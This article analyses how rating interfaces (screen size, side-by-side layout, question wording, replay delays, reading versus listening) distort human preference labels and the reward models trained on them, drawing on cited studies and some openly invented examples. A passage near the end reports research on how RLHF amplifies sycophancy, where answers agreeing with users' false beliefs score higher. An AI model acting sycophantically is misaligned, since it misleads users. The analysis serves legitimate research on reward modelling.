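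To find out whether phones cause rater errors, researchers would need to show people answers with known mistakes. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) did this with answers of different lengths. People correctly rejected an estimated 54% of wrong answers of medium length, but only 25% of short ones and 31% of long ones. A medium-length answer may feel long on a phone, so phone readers might miss more of its mistakes, but the experiment did not compare devices.

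Research on chatbots adds only a little. One chatbot experiment in *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) used only desktops and laptops. The paper says the results may not apply to phones, where people may type less and expect a more casual style. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2019), 95 of the 282 people surveyed by a chatbot used phones or tablets. Device was not significantly associated with response quality or engagement, but participants chose their own devices and were answering questions rather than judging answers.

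The type of device may matter as well as the size of its screen. In an experiment from *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), people rated a smart speaker's competence at 5.68 on average, a robot's at 5.40 and a tablet's at 5.24. Only the difference between the speaker and the tablet was reliable, and the type of device accounted for about 3% of the variation (partial eta squared). People were rating the devices themselves, so the result doesn't show that they would rate the same answer differently on each.

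### Two answers together or one alone

A phone also has little room for two long answers side by side. A voting site may have to stack them or show them one at a time, which can change the outcome of the vote even if people read as accurately on a phone as on a laptop.

Psychologists distinguish *joint evaluation*, in which people see the options together, from *separate evaluation*, in which they see only one. Hsee (1996) illustrated the difference with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only the smaller dictionary tended to value it more highly than people who saw only the larger one valued theirs, but people who saw both valued the larger one more.

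The usual explanation is the *evaluability hypothesis*, which Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues set out in a review of such reversals. It holds that some qualities are hard to judge in isolation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. A second dictionary gives them something to compare the number of entries with. According to Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options*, people who see a single option compare it with what they imagine is average, while people who see two compare them with each other.

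The same reversal could happen with AI answers. Suppose someone asks how to cut a heating bill. Answer A gives four good suggestions in clean prose. Answer B gives eight equally good suggestions but has several typing errors. A rater who sees one answer can't easily tell how many suggestions are missing, and so relies mostly on tidiness. With both answers on the page, the difference in completeness is obvious and gets more weight. The numbers in this example are invented:

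| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, out of 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Tidiness, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Score alone (0.2 × completeness + 0.8 × tidiness) | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Score side by side (0.7 × completeness + 0.3 × tidiness) | 5.5 | 7.4 |

People rate Answer A higher when they rate the answers separately, but they prefer Answer B when they compare the two. The wording of the answers and the rater's opinion of each quality are the same in both cases, but the rater gives the qualities different weights.

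Some reversals of this kind show that separate evaluation leads to errors. In one experiment in Hsee (1998), people who judged the sets separately favored a set of 24 intact dishes over a set with the same 24, another 7 intact dishes and a few broken ones. When people saw both sets, they preferred the larger one, which includes everything in the smaller one.

In other cases, neither layout produces an obviously correct answer. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) repeats an example collected by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanor conviction, and the other would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record. People tend to prefer the candidate with the clean record in separate evaluation and the one who would create more jobs in joint evaluation. Someone whose preference changes may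 be weighing two legitimate concerns differently.

People normally see only one AI answer, so joint evaluation isn't always the better guide to how they will feel about it in use. Comparing two answers can reveal that one has left out something important, but it can also draw attention to a small difference that nobody would have noticed otherwise. A rating of a single answer comes closer than a vote between two to measuring whether the answer would satisfy someone who never saw the alternative.

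When two answers appear one after the other, the rater can compare the second with the first, but has no other answer in mind when judging the first. In the experiment with PRISM's answers, both readers and listeners slightly favored the second.

### Ratings and choices

Researchers often treat ratings and choices as two ways to measure the same preference. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this with 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. One group of 13 crowdworkers rated each answer on its own, from 1 to 7. Another group of 13 saw the answers in pairs and either picked one or called them equal. Both groups had the same guidelines, which asked them to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The researchers combined three people's judgments of each item and converted the ratings into choices by counting the higher-rated answer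 as the winner.

The two methods gave the same result for 40.6% of the pairs. Bansal and colleagues describe the other 60% or so as disagreements, but these are of two very different kinds:

| Result for the pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| A tie by both methods | 13.3% |
| A tie by one method and a winner by the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ratings and direct choices gave opposite winners for only about one pair in seven. Among pairs where both methods produced a winner, they agreed 66% of the time. Most of the remaining disagreement came from ties, which occurred in 41% of pairs with ratings and 31% with direct choices. Ties are common when people use only a few points on a scale, and about 80% of the answers had ratings above 4, so many pairs had equal scores.

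Even 66% is low, since guessing would give about 50%. But the study's own figures suggest that much of the disagreement is noise. To measure how well people agreed when making choices, the researchers compared one person's choice with the majority of three others. They gave full credit for a match and half credit when only one side called a tie. The score was 62.7%. We can apply the same rule to the comparison between ratings and choices:

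```
40.6% + (45.0% ÷ 2) = 63.1%
```

By this measure, ratings agreed with choices (63.1%) about as well as one person's choices agreed with other people's (62.7%). The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first figure is for two groups of three people and the second is for one person and a group. Groups should agree more closely than individuals do, so the method probably has some effect of its own, but the study can't separate that from the effect of using different people for each method.

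Another test comes closer to Hsee's experiments. People saw two answers together and rated each from 1 to 7, the same scale as in the separate ratings, so only the layout differed. The joint and separate ratings still disagreed on which answer won, or whether they tied, in 58% of 500 comparisons. This suggests that the type of scale isn't the main problem. However, the researchers do not report how often a second round of separate ratings would have disagreed with the first, which is the natural baseline.

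Participants' explanations don't show a consistent pattern either. In the example in the paper's summary, people rated the denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one when comparing the two directly. In a later example, people chose the denser answer in the direct comparison but rated it lower. The study had no independent record of which answer was better, so we can't tell which method produced more errors.

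The method still determines which labels a developer gets. Ratings gave a winner for 59% of pairs and direct choices for 69%, but only 41.5% of pairs had a winner by both methods. The methods differ most on pairs that people find hard to separate. Bansal and colleagues found that pairs with inconsistent results across the two methods had closer ratings on average than pairs with consistent results.

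### The question the rater answers

People can also judge the same pair differently when the question changes. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They said which answer seemed more likely to be human-written and which they would rather like or endorse. Answers that an AI wrote without special techniques lost the first comparison 93.3% of the time but won the second 60.4% of the time. If both figures cover the same comparisons, in at least 53.7% of them people preferred the AI answer even though it seemed less likely to be human-written. Both questions appeared on the same page, so answering one may have influenced the answer to the other.

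Subtler changes in a question can have a similar effect. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether an interface could lead people to choose according to a particular rule. Participants learned a simple driving game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. It loses a point for most moves, gains a point for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. If it hits a sheep, it loses 50 points and the game ends. Participants then compared short paths, most of them three moves long.

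A path can be good in two ways. Its *partial return* is the number of points the vehicle has gained or lost so far. Its *regret* is the number of points by which the path has reduced the best possible final score. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination on an ordinary road. One path goes straight toward the destination, and the other goes the opposite way and picks up a coin on the third move:

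| Path | Partial return | Best possible final score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the destination | −3 | 46 | 0 |
| Away from it, with one coin | −2 | 41 | 5 |

Someone who judges by partial return should choose the coin, while someone who judges by regret should go toward the destination. Either partial return or regret can supply the scores in a Bradley–Terry-type formula. An algorithm that learns from people's choices has to be built on the assumption that they used one of these rules, and it will interpret the choices incorrectly if they used the other.

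The researchers tried three ways of steering people toward a rule, each with a control group:

- They displayed the partial return or the regret of each path while people chose. They did not tell anyone to use the numbers.
- They taught people to calculate partial return or an equivalent of regret, and gave them practice with feedback. They then asked directly which path did better by that measure.
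- They changed only the wording of the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage the use of partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage the use of regret.

In a variation on the training, people learned a rule in the driving game and then applied it in a space game with different scores. In a variation on the wording, the researchers added tunnels with random exits, so that a good decision could turn out badly. With the tunnels added, regret depends on the quality of the decision, while another rule, *change in expected return*, depends on how things turned out and on the prospects from that point. To encourage people to use this rule, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

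The table shows how often each rule correctly predicted people's choices.

| Intervention | Rule | People (steered, control) | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
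| | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Wording | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Wording, with random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| | Regret | 10, 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Displaying the numbers had a large effect. Changing only the wording increased the use of partial return by about 10 points but did not make people rely more on regret. One likely reason is that regret already predicted around 70% of the control group's choices, so people may have been thinking about the quality of the decision without a prompt. In the game with tunnels, neither question significantly changed how accurately its intended rule predicted choices. By another statistical measure, the question meant to encourage the use of change in expected return made choices fit regret better, so designers can't assume that raters will understand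 a question as intended.

The evidence is strongest for the displayed numbers, because the other experiments were small. In the main wording experiment, nine people per group made 50 choices each. The significance tests appear to treat these choices as independent, although one person's choices are likely to resemble each other. This makes the results look more certain than they are.

Many people also failed the checks for attention and understanding. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 participants in the wording experiment and 19 of the 49 in the original training experiment. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the people who remained in each group may have differed in more than their training.

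Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that these interventions leave people's underlying goals unchanged and affect only how they express them. Participants' responses support this. After the original training, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. The partial-return group still applied its rule about as consistently as the regret group, so its members were mostly answering the question correctly, even if they disagreed with the rule.

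In most of the experiments that matched the question to the algorithm, scoring rules learned from the steered choices led to near-optimal driving more often than rules learned from the control group's choices. The main exception was training on partial return. The researchers attribute this partly to having too few comparisons in which one path ended early, because the algorithm needs those comparisons to work out the scores.

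The results do not transfer directly to chatbots. The experimenters knew the true value of every move in the game, but nobody has such values for explanations or poems. Also, the two rules usually give different results only when an action affects later ones, and most language model training treats each answer as a single decision. The distinction could matter in longer conversations. If a user says that a laptop won't start, one assistant might immediately suggest a reset while another asks whether any lights come on. A rater judging immediate usefulness may prefer the reset, while one judging which reply is the better next step may prefer the question.

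Raters may also choose differently because they know how their choices will be used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who thought they were training an AI sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm. Their labels reflected what they thought the system should learn more than what they preferred.

### Deadlines and other people's questions

No experiment appears to have set different deadlines for people comparing AI answers. The search studies provide little evidence about deadlines. Ong and colleagues allowed up to 45 minutes for six topics, but people spent about four minutes on each, so the limit can't have affected many of them.

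A short deadline would probably make raters rely more on qualities they can judge quickly, such as tidiness or length. It would also affect some interfaces more than others. Listeners took much longer than readers to judge PRISM's answers, so the same limit would cut off more listeners. A test with planted mistakes could show whether hurried raters accept more wrong answers. If they did, the deadline would clearly be causing errors. A preference for short answers under time pressure would be harder to classify as an error, since many users are in a hurry too.

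Raters who judge answers to a stranger's question may not know what that person needed. Some studies avoid this problem by having people ask their own questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), adults with a health question of their own discussed it for at least three minutes with each of two chatbots, in random order, one of which was designed to ask clarifying questions. They then rated each chatbot on six qualities, including how well it had understood their goal and tailored its help to their situation, two things that a stranger reading the conversation afterwards could only guess at.

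That study did not have strangers judge the same conversations, so it doesn't measure how much their judgments would differ from the askers'. The similar average ratings from askers and strangers in the experiment with PRISM's answers don't settle the question either. A direct test would have both groups judge the same pairs, then give some of the strangers a short description of the asker's situation. If the description brought their choices closer to the asker's, the strangers had been making errors because they lacked information. If it made no difference, they probably wanted something different from an answer than the asker did.

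## What a reward model learns when the interface is not among its inputs

To see what a text-only reward model learns, write the rater's score for an answer as the sum of three parts:

```
u(y, d) = q(y) + e(d) + m(y, d)
```

Here *y* is the text and *d* is its delivery, such as streaming or replay. The first part, *q*, is the quality of the text. The second, *e*, is a bonus or penalty that the delivery gives every text equally. The third, *m*, is the interaction, which covers any further effect the delivery has on this particular text. People always judge a text under some delivery, so the split needs a reference condition, where *e* and *m* are zero and *q* is the text's score. In the examples below, the reference condition is text streaming onto a screen or, in the comparison with speech, text that people read.

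Suppose raters choose between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, using these full scores. The reward model has to account for the same votes with a single number per text, *r(y)*. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what training does when no set of single scores fits the votes exactly. It brings the model's predicted win rates as close as possible to the actual ones, and the pairs that raters compared most often count the most. With one pair of answers and enough votes, the model can match the actual win rate, and the learned gap is:

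```
r(A) − r(B) = ln( w / (1 − w) )
```

Here *w* is answer A's win rate over all votes, regardless of how the answers were delivered. The size and direction of the error depend on how delivery affects that average.

### When chance decides the delivery

compar:IA supplies a realistic size for a delivery effect. In comparisons where both answers had gone through the random draw and only one was a replay, Chen and colleagues found that the replay won 26% of decisive votes. That corresponds to a penalty of ln(0.74 / 0.26), or about 1.05.

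Now suppose that answer A is better than answer B by 1.0, and that the site replays each of them half the time, independently. There are four equally common situations:

| Delivery | Gap in raters' scores | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both streamed | 1.00 | 73.1% |
| Both replayed | 1.00 | 73.1% |
| Only A replayed | −0.05 | 48.8% |
| Only B replayed | 2.05 | 88.6% |
| Average | 1.00 | 70.9% |

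The average gap in raters' scores is still 1.0, but the model learns a gap of ln(0.709 / 0.291), or 0.89. The learned gap is smaller because the logistic curve flattens as win rates approach 100%, so a replay of B raises A's win rate by only 15.5 points, while a replay of A lowers it by 24.3. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) explains, for a similar problem, that single votes collected across many contexts reveal the average win probability, not the average gap in utility.

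The 1.05 is itself an average over many pairs of answers, so it has probably shrunk in the same way. The penalty on a typical pair may have been somewhat larger.

However large the penalty is, A still ranks above the other answer, because the penalty affects both answers equally often and the votes in which both had the same delivery favor A. Even if a replay lost every vote against a stream, A would win 61.6% of all votes, and the learned gap would be 0.47.

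The gaps also shrink by roughly the same proportion. With the replay penalty at 1.05, a true gap of 0.2 becomes 0.18 and a true gap of 3 becomes 2.77, so the learned scores are close to a scaled-down copy of the true ones. The main drawback is that a developer would need more votes, about a quarter more in this example, to establish with the same confidence that A is better.

### When delivery depends on where the answer came from

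The result is very different if the site always delivers a source's answers the same way. Suppose sources A and B are equally good, but the site always replays A's answers and always streams B's. A wins 26% of the votes, and the model learns a gap of −1.05 between two answers of the same quality.

More votes make this worse in one respect, because they make the developer more certain of a number that has nothing to do with the text. The standard error of the measured win rate falls from 4.4 percentage points with 100 votes to 0.44 with 10,000. No analysis of the texts and votes can uncover the mistake, because the votes look the same as they would if both answers had streamed and A really had been worse.

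Delivery doesn't have to depend entirely on the source to cause trouble. For two equally good answers and a penalty of 1.05, the win rate is:

```
w = 0.5 + 0.24 × (share of B's appearances replayed − share of A's appearances replayed)
```

If a site replayed one model's answers 74% of the time and another's 42%, the first model would win 42.3% of votes between equally good answers, and the false gap would be −0.31. Both replay rates were seen on compar:IA, in different weeks.

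So far, the false gap belongs only to the texts that raters saw. A reward model is useful because it can score new answers, and it can carry the error over to them only through something in the text that marks the source. Suppose the model whose answers the site replays often begins by restating the question, while its rival rarely does, and raters don't care either way. If this habit is the only difference the reward model can pick up, the penalty it learns depends on how reliably the habit identifies the source:

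| Replayed answers that restate the question | Streamed answers that restate the question | Learned penalty for restating |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.02 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The reward model would then give a lower score to any new answer that restates the question, even one from a different source that streams normally. If nothing in the text identifies the source, the model can at most memorize the scores of particular answers, and the error doesn't carry over to new ones.

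The marker could be length, formatting or a characteristic phrase. A service might store its standard refusals and show them at once, while it streams everything else. Raters who dislike instant text would then vote against refusals more often than their wording deserves, and a reward model can easily recognize refusals from that wording. In the usual account of length bias, raters respond to length itself, and the causal diagram in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) shows this as a direct path from a feature such as length to the human label. Confounding by delivery can produce a bias even if raters are indifferent to the feature.

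### When the value of the text depends on the delivery

Delivery can also change how much people value a feature of the text. For the answers from PRISM, Broukhim and colleagues found that each extra standard deviation of length in characters was associated with ratings 4.92 points higher from readers and 3.52 points higher from listeners.

Take two answers, one of them a standard deviation longer than the other but 4 points worse in every other respect:

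```
read:   4.92 − 4 = +0.92   the longer answer wins
heard:  3.52 − 4 = −0.48   the shorter answer wins
```

A reward model trained on readers' votes learns to score the longer answer higher, which is correct for readers. If a developer then uses the model to train a voice assistant, it ranks this pair incorrectly. Another million votes from readers would help estimate the 0.92 more precisely but would provide no information about the 3.52.

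Adding listeners' votes to the pool without recording who listened doesn't solve the problem either. If both groups turn small differences in ratings into votes at the same rate, the learned order would switch once listeners supplied about two thirds of the votes. Listeners seem to pick a winner on smaller differences, which would lower that share. The model can give each text only one score, so whichever order it learns will be wrong for one of the two groups.

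The length effect alone would reverse few pairs. When two answers differ by one standard deviation in length, their order changes between reading and listening only if the longer one is otherwise between 3.52 and 4.92 points worse, a range of 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. The estimates of the length effect are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 2.65 to 7.18 for reading and 1.16 to 5.88 for listening, so the range may be wider or may not exist.

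The variation between prompts matters more. Across prompts, the shift that listening caused in the gap between two answers had a standard deviation of 12.9 points. If these shifts are normally distributed and unrelated to readers' preferences, an answer that is truly 10 points ahead among readers would be behind among listeners for about 22% of prompts, and one that is 20 points ahead would be behind for about 6%. Most of these reversals have no known cause in the text, so a developer couldn't correct for them by adjusting for length.

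### The hidden-context theorem

These are all instances of a more general problem that *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls *hidden context*, meaning information that affects people's preferences but isn't among the reward model's inputs. The paper's examples include the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied and even the day of the week, and an interface condition also fits the definition.

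Their main theorem concerns the Borda count, named after a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. In preference learning, the Borda count of an answer is its average chance of winning against the other answers in the set:

```
Borda count of A = average over rivals B of P(A preferred to B)
```

The probability is an average over the hidden context. The theorem states that a Bradley–Terry reward model gives A a higher score than B if, and only if, A has the higher Borda count. It rests on several conditions:

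- There is a finite set of answers, raters compare pairs drawn uniformly at random from it, and the number of votes is unlimited.
- The chance that A beats B doesn't depend on which of them appears first.
- The model can assign any score to any answer, and training finds the scores with the lowest loss. A small penalty on large scores guarantees that such a minimum exists.

At the lowest loss, the model's predicted number of wins for each answer matches that answer's actual number, apart from a correction for the small penalty. The predicted number rises with the answer's score, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score.

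Real preference data meet these conditions only roughly. Voting sites don't draw pairs uniformly, and a neural network can't give every text an arbitrary score. When raters compare some pairs more often than others, the result from Pukdee and colleagues is the better guide because it allows for this.

The Borda count can differ from people's average preference because it measures how often an answer wins, not how strongly people prefer it. In an invented example, 80% of raters read answers on a screen and prefer one with a table by 1.0. The other 20% use a speaker, which reads out every vertical bar, and they prefer the version without the table by 5.0. The table lowers the average score by 0.2, but the answer with the table wins 58.6% of the votes, so the reward model scores it 0.35 higher. A listener's strong objection counts for little more than a mild one because no answer can lose more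 than 100% of its votes.

A second theorem shows that the learned order does match the order of average scores if the hidden context shifts each answer's score independently, the shifts all follow the same distribution, and they are not too unusual. Random replays meet these conditions, which is why the order stayed the same in the first example.

When one source is always replayed, the condition fails, but the reward model still learns the correct order of average scores for the answers *as delivered*, since raters did like those answers less on that page. It is a mistake to use that order as a measure of the text itself.

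When the interface affects some answers more than others, a reward model may be unable to learn even the average score as delivered. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average scores from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited votes on every pair. This is because different underlying preferences can produce the same votes. In the table example, the votes would be the same if the listeners had disliked the table by 10 instead of 5.

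Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of hidden context on trained reward models. They used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They then gave each reward model pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm:

| Labels used for training | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
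|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, unmarked | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of label learned a compromise between the two questions, and its inputs didn't indicate which question each label answered. The hidden context was the question raters answered, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of speed, rendering or speech. It does show that an unrecorded condition can change which answers a trained reward model scores higher, even without the theorem's idealized assumptions.

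### How optimization can enlarge a small error

Training a language model against a reward model's scores can make a small error in them much more visible. Developers normally penalize the language model for moving away from its original behavior, and the strength of this penalty, λ, determines how far the scores can change it. In the ideal case, training ends with:

```
new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / λ)
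```

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use this formula to follow a small bias through training. Their paper presents a hypothesis about stressed raters and has no experiment, but the arithmetic applies equally to an interface. Suppose a fifth of the votes come from conditions that raise an answer's win rate by 15 points. Its overall win rate against an equally good rival rises from 50% to 53%, which gives a learned gap of 0.12. If the language model originally produced the two answers equally often, the result after training depends on λ:

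| λ | Change in the odds | Share of the favored answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.1 | × 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | × 11 | 92% |

The language model reproduces the raters' slight preference when λ is 1, but when λ is 0.05, it gives the favored answer more than 90% of the time, even though neither answer is better.

Another common method, *best-of-N*, generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so even a small error decides the choice when the answers are otherwise equal. If half of all candidates restate the question and the reward model penalizes this by 0.01, best-of-8 selects an answer that restates the question only when all eight candidates do, which happens 0.4% of the time. Real candidates also differ in quality, so an error that small would decide only near-ties.

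Whether optimization makes a feature more common depends on all the answers the language model might give. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition for the ideal formula above. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the change in its frequency is:

```
change = s × (1 − s) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z
```

Here *s* is the share of answers with the feature before training. *M₁* is the average of e^(score / λ) among answers with the feature, *M₀* is the average among answers without it, and *Z* is the average among all answers.

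The formula shows that a delivery error sometimes has little or no effect. If the language model almost never or almost always uses the feature, *s* × (1 − *s*) is close to zero, and there is too little variation for training to change much. If a delivery effect adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt, it cancels out. And a feature with a false bonus can still become rarer if it often comes with real faults that lower the score by more than the bonus raises it.

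Random replays are nearly harmless because they shrink every score to the same 89% of its proper size. This has the same effect as making the penalty about 12% stronger, which a developer can offset by lowering λ. Best-of-N selects the same answer as before because the order of the scores doesn't change.

Strong optimization can also reverse the effect of weak optimization. Suppose slow loading has led a reward model to score long answers at −0.2 and short answers at 0, but it mistakenly gives one long answer in a hundred a score of 5. The language model starts out producing equal numbers of long and short answers. Weak optimization (λ = 10) lowers the share of long answers to 49.7%. Strong optimization (λ = 1) raises it to 69.6%, because the mistaken high scores outweigh the penalty on the other long answers. A developer who checked only the average scores of long and short answers would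 expect the share to fall.

Shapira and colleagues tested the general mechanism on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each question containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When they applied best-of-N to answers from another language model, sycophancy became more common on those prompts as N grew, and less common on the others. In these tests, the sign of the average score gap therefore predicted whether sycophancy rose or fell, although a reversal was possible. Nobody appears to have run the same test on an error caused by delivery.

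Optimization could also make the interaction between length and speech matter more than the narrow window of 1.4 points suggests. Few ordinary pairs of answers fall inside that window. But a language model rewarded by readers' standards gains from adding length until another standard deviation would lose it 4.92 points in other respects, while by listeners' standards it should stop when the loss reaches 3.52. If the length effects hold beyond the answers in the experiment, training would push the model through the range where readers and listeners disagree.

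## Evidence on reward models used in a different setting

The most direct way to find out whether an interface leads a reward model astray is a two-by-two test. Researchers would show the same pairs of answers through two interfaces, such as text and speech, and train one reward model on the choices made through each. They would then test both models on new choices from both groups. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

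| | Accuracy on readers' choices | Accuracy on listeners' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on readers' choices | 72% | 61% |
| Trained on listeners' choices | 63% | 68% |

The useful comparisons are within a column, where both models predict the same people's choices. The reader-trained model is 7 points less accurate than the listener-trained model on listeners' choices, and the order reverses on readers' choices. If one model were more accurate in both columns, the reason would probably be that its labels were cleaner. The reader-trained model is also 11 points less accurate on listeners' choices than on readers', but this is weaker evidence because listeners' choices may be noisier and harder for any model to predict.

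A fair test would assign raters to interfaces at random, give both reward models the same number of labels, and use test prompts that neither model had seen. It would also train two models on labels from separate groups of raters using the same interface, to measure how much the models differ when only the raters change. The test set would need several hundred pairs. If the two models disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 pairs and 1.6 with 1,000.

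This design detects interactions, because a bonus or penalty that both answers share cancels out. To study delivery that depends on an answer's source, researchers would have to make delivery depend on source when collecting one set of labels and randomize it when collecting the other.

We know of no published two-by-two test of text against speech. The studies of latency, rendering and device in earlier sections measured human judgments, and it is less clear whether anyone has run a two-by-two test on those conditions. The experiment with runnable code is only a partial test because its AI judges were not trained on the votes, though they usually predicted votes better when given the results of running the code.

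For speech, some of the necessary data already exist. Broukhim and colleagues have released readers' and listeners' ratings of the same 100 pairs of answers, along with recordings of both answers for all 3,113 conversations in the larger collection they drew from. A hundred pairs are too few to train a reward model but enough for a rough check of an existing one. The winning answer differed between readers and listeners on 47 prompts, and on each of these a reward model's choice must match one group's or the other's. By our calculation, it would have to match the readers' choice on at least 31 of the 47 to show clearly that the model agrees more with readers. Many of the 47 differences are probably noise, so this check could easily miss a real tendency to agree with one group.

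The researchers also had AI models from three families rate the answers as text and as audio. In all three families, the models' audio ratings were closer to the listeners' ratings than the models' text ratings were to the readers'. A crossed test would also compare the models' text ratings with the listeners' ratings.

### Crossed tests of other changes

Bansal and colleagues ran a crossed test of a different change, in which raters chose between two answers instead of rating one at a time. They trained the reward models on labels from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, because they had too few human labels. One reward model learned from 24,600 ratings and the other from 46,500 comparisons, minus the ties. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B answers to each of 553 new instructions.

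People compared the selected answers with those of a stronger model, DaVinci-003, again by both methods. A randomly chosen Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the direct choices. The table shows how many points each reward model added to the win rate:

| Reward model trained on | People chose directly | People rated each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | +5.3 | +5.0 |
| Direct choices | +11.2 | +4.3 |

The reward model trained on choices did much better than the one trained on ratings when people chose between answers, but the two differed by a negligible 0.7 points when people rated answers. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each way of judging favors the reward model trained the same way, though the evidence for that comes mostly from the choices. We estimate that the full interaction between training method and judging method, 6.6 points, has a standard error of about 4, so it could be chance.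 However, the pattern also appeared when GPT-3.5 judged the answers and when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons before training.

The driving-game experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used human labels and changed only the interface, in one case only the wording of the question. The algorithm usually learned better reward functions from the steered choices than from the control group's. This is direct evidence that an interface can change the reward function learned from people's choices. However, some groups were very small, and the researchers judged the reward functions by comparing curves rather than with a statistical test. A reward function for a small game is also far simpler than a reward model for language.

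### Training on listeners' choices

The closest evidence for speech comes from Cho and colleagues' work on "speechworthy" models. They first surveyed people about GPT-4's answers to 80 prompts, such as "How do I start running?" Three people judged each answer as text and three judged it as audio, on six scales from 0 to 2. A low score for length meant the answer was too short or too long, and a low score for information meant it gave too little or too much.

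| Quality | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Accuracy | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

The last three differences were statistically significant. When people marked an answer down for length or information, they said there was too much about nine times in ten. They apparently judged relevance, helpfulness and accuracy much the same in speech as in text, but those scores were so close to the maximum that the scales had little room to show a difference.

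The survey suggested that answers written for readers were too long for listeners, so Cho and colleagues collected preferences from people who only listened. They generated answers with three models (Falcon 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), using four sets of instructions and three randomness settings, and added a human-written answer for each prompt. The instructions ranged from a simple request to be a helpful voice assistant to detailed advice on writing answers to be heard. Software read the prompts and answers aloud, and raters had to hear both answers in full before choosing. The resulting dataset, SpeechPref, has more than 20,000 labeled pairs.

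The researchers used these labels to train two small open models, Falcon 7B and OLMo 7B. They tried both direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method for which they trained a reward model on the listeners' choices. They also gave the models detailed instructions for speech, with and without worked examples, and combined these with the training.

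New listeners then compared the versions, judging 60 pairs of answers per comparison. Every version beat the original model, by 13.5 to 56.7 percentage points (wins minus losses). The versions that combined DPO, instructions and examples won or tied roughly three quarters of their comparisons with the originals. They also beat the versions with only instructions and examples, by 19.2 points for OLMo and 10 for Falcon. With 60 pairs, these leads have a standard error of roughly 10 points, so the extra benefit of the listeners' labels is uncertain. PPO and DPO tied for Falcon, and DPO was slightly ahead for OLMo.

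The average length of the answers, in words, shows that listeners' labels did more than make everything shorter:

| Version | OLMo | Falcon |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 211 | 45 |
| Detailed instructions | 141 | 40 |
| Instructions and examples | 109 | 48 |
| Trained on listeners' choices (DPO) | 175 | 41 |
| DPO, instructions and examples | 96 | 51 |

OLMo's long answers shrank most when the model had instructions and examples as well as training. Falcon's answers were already short, and its most successful version wrote slightly longer ones in simpler language.

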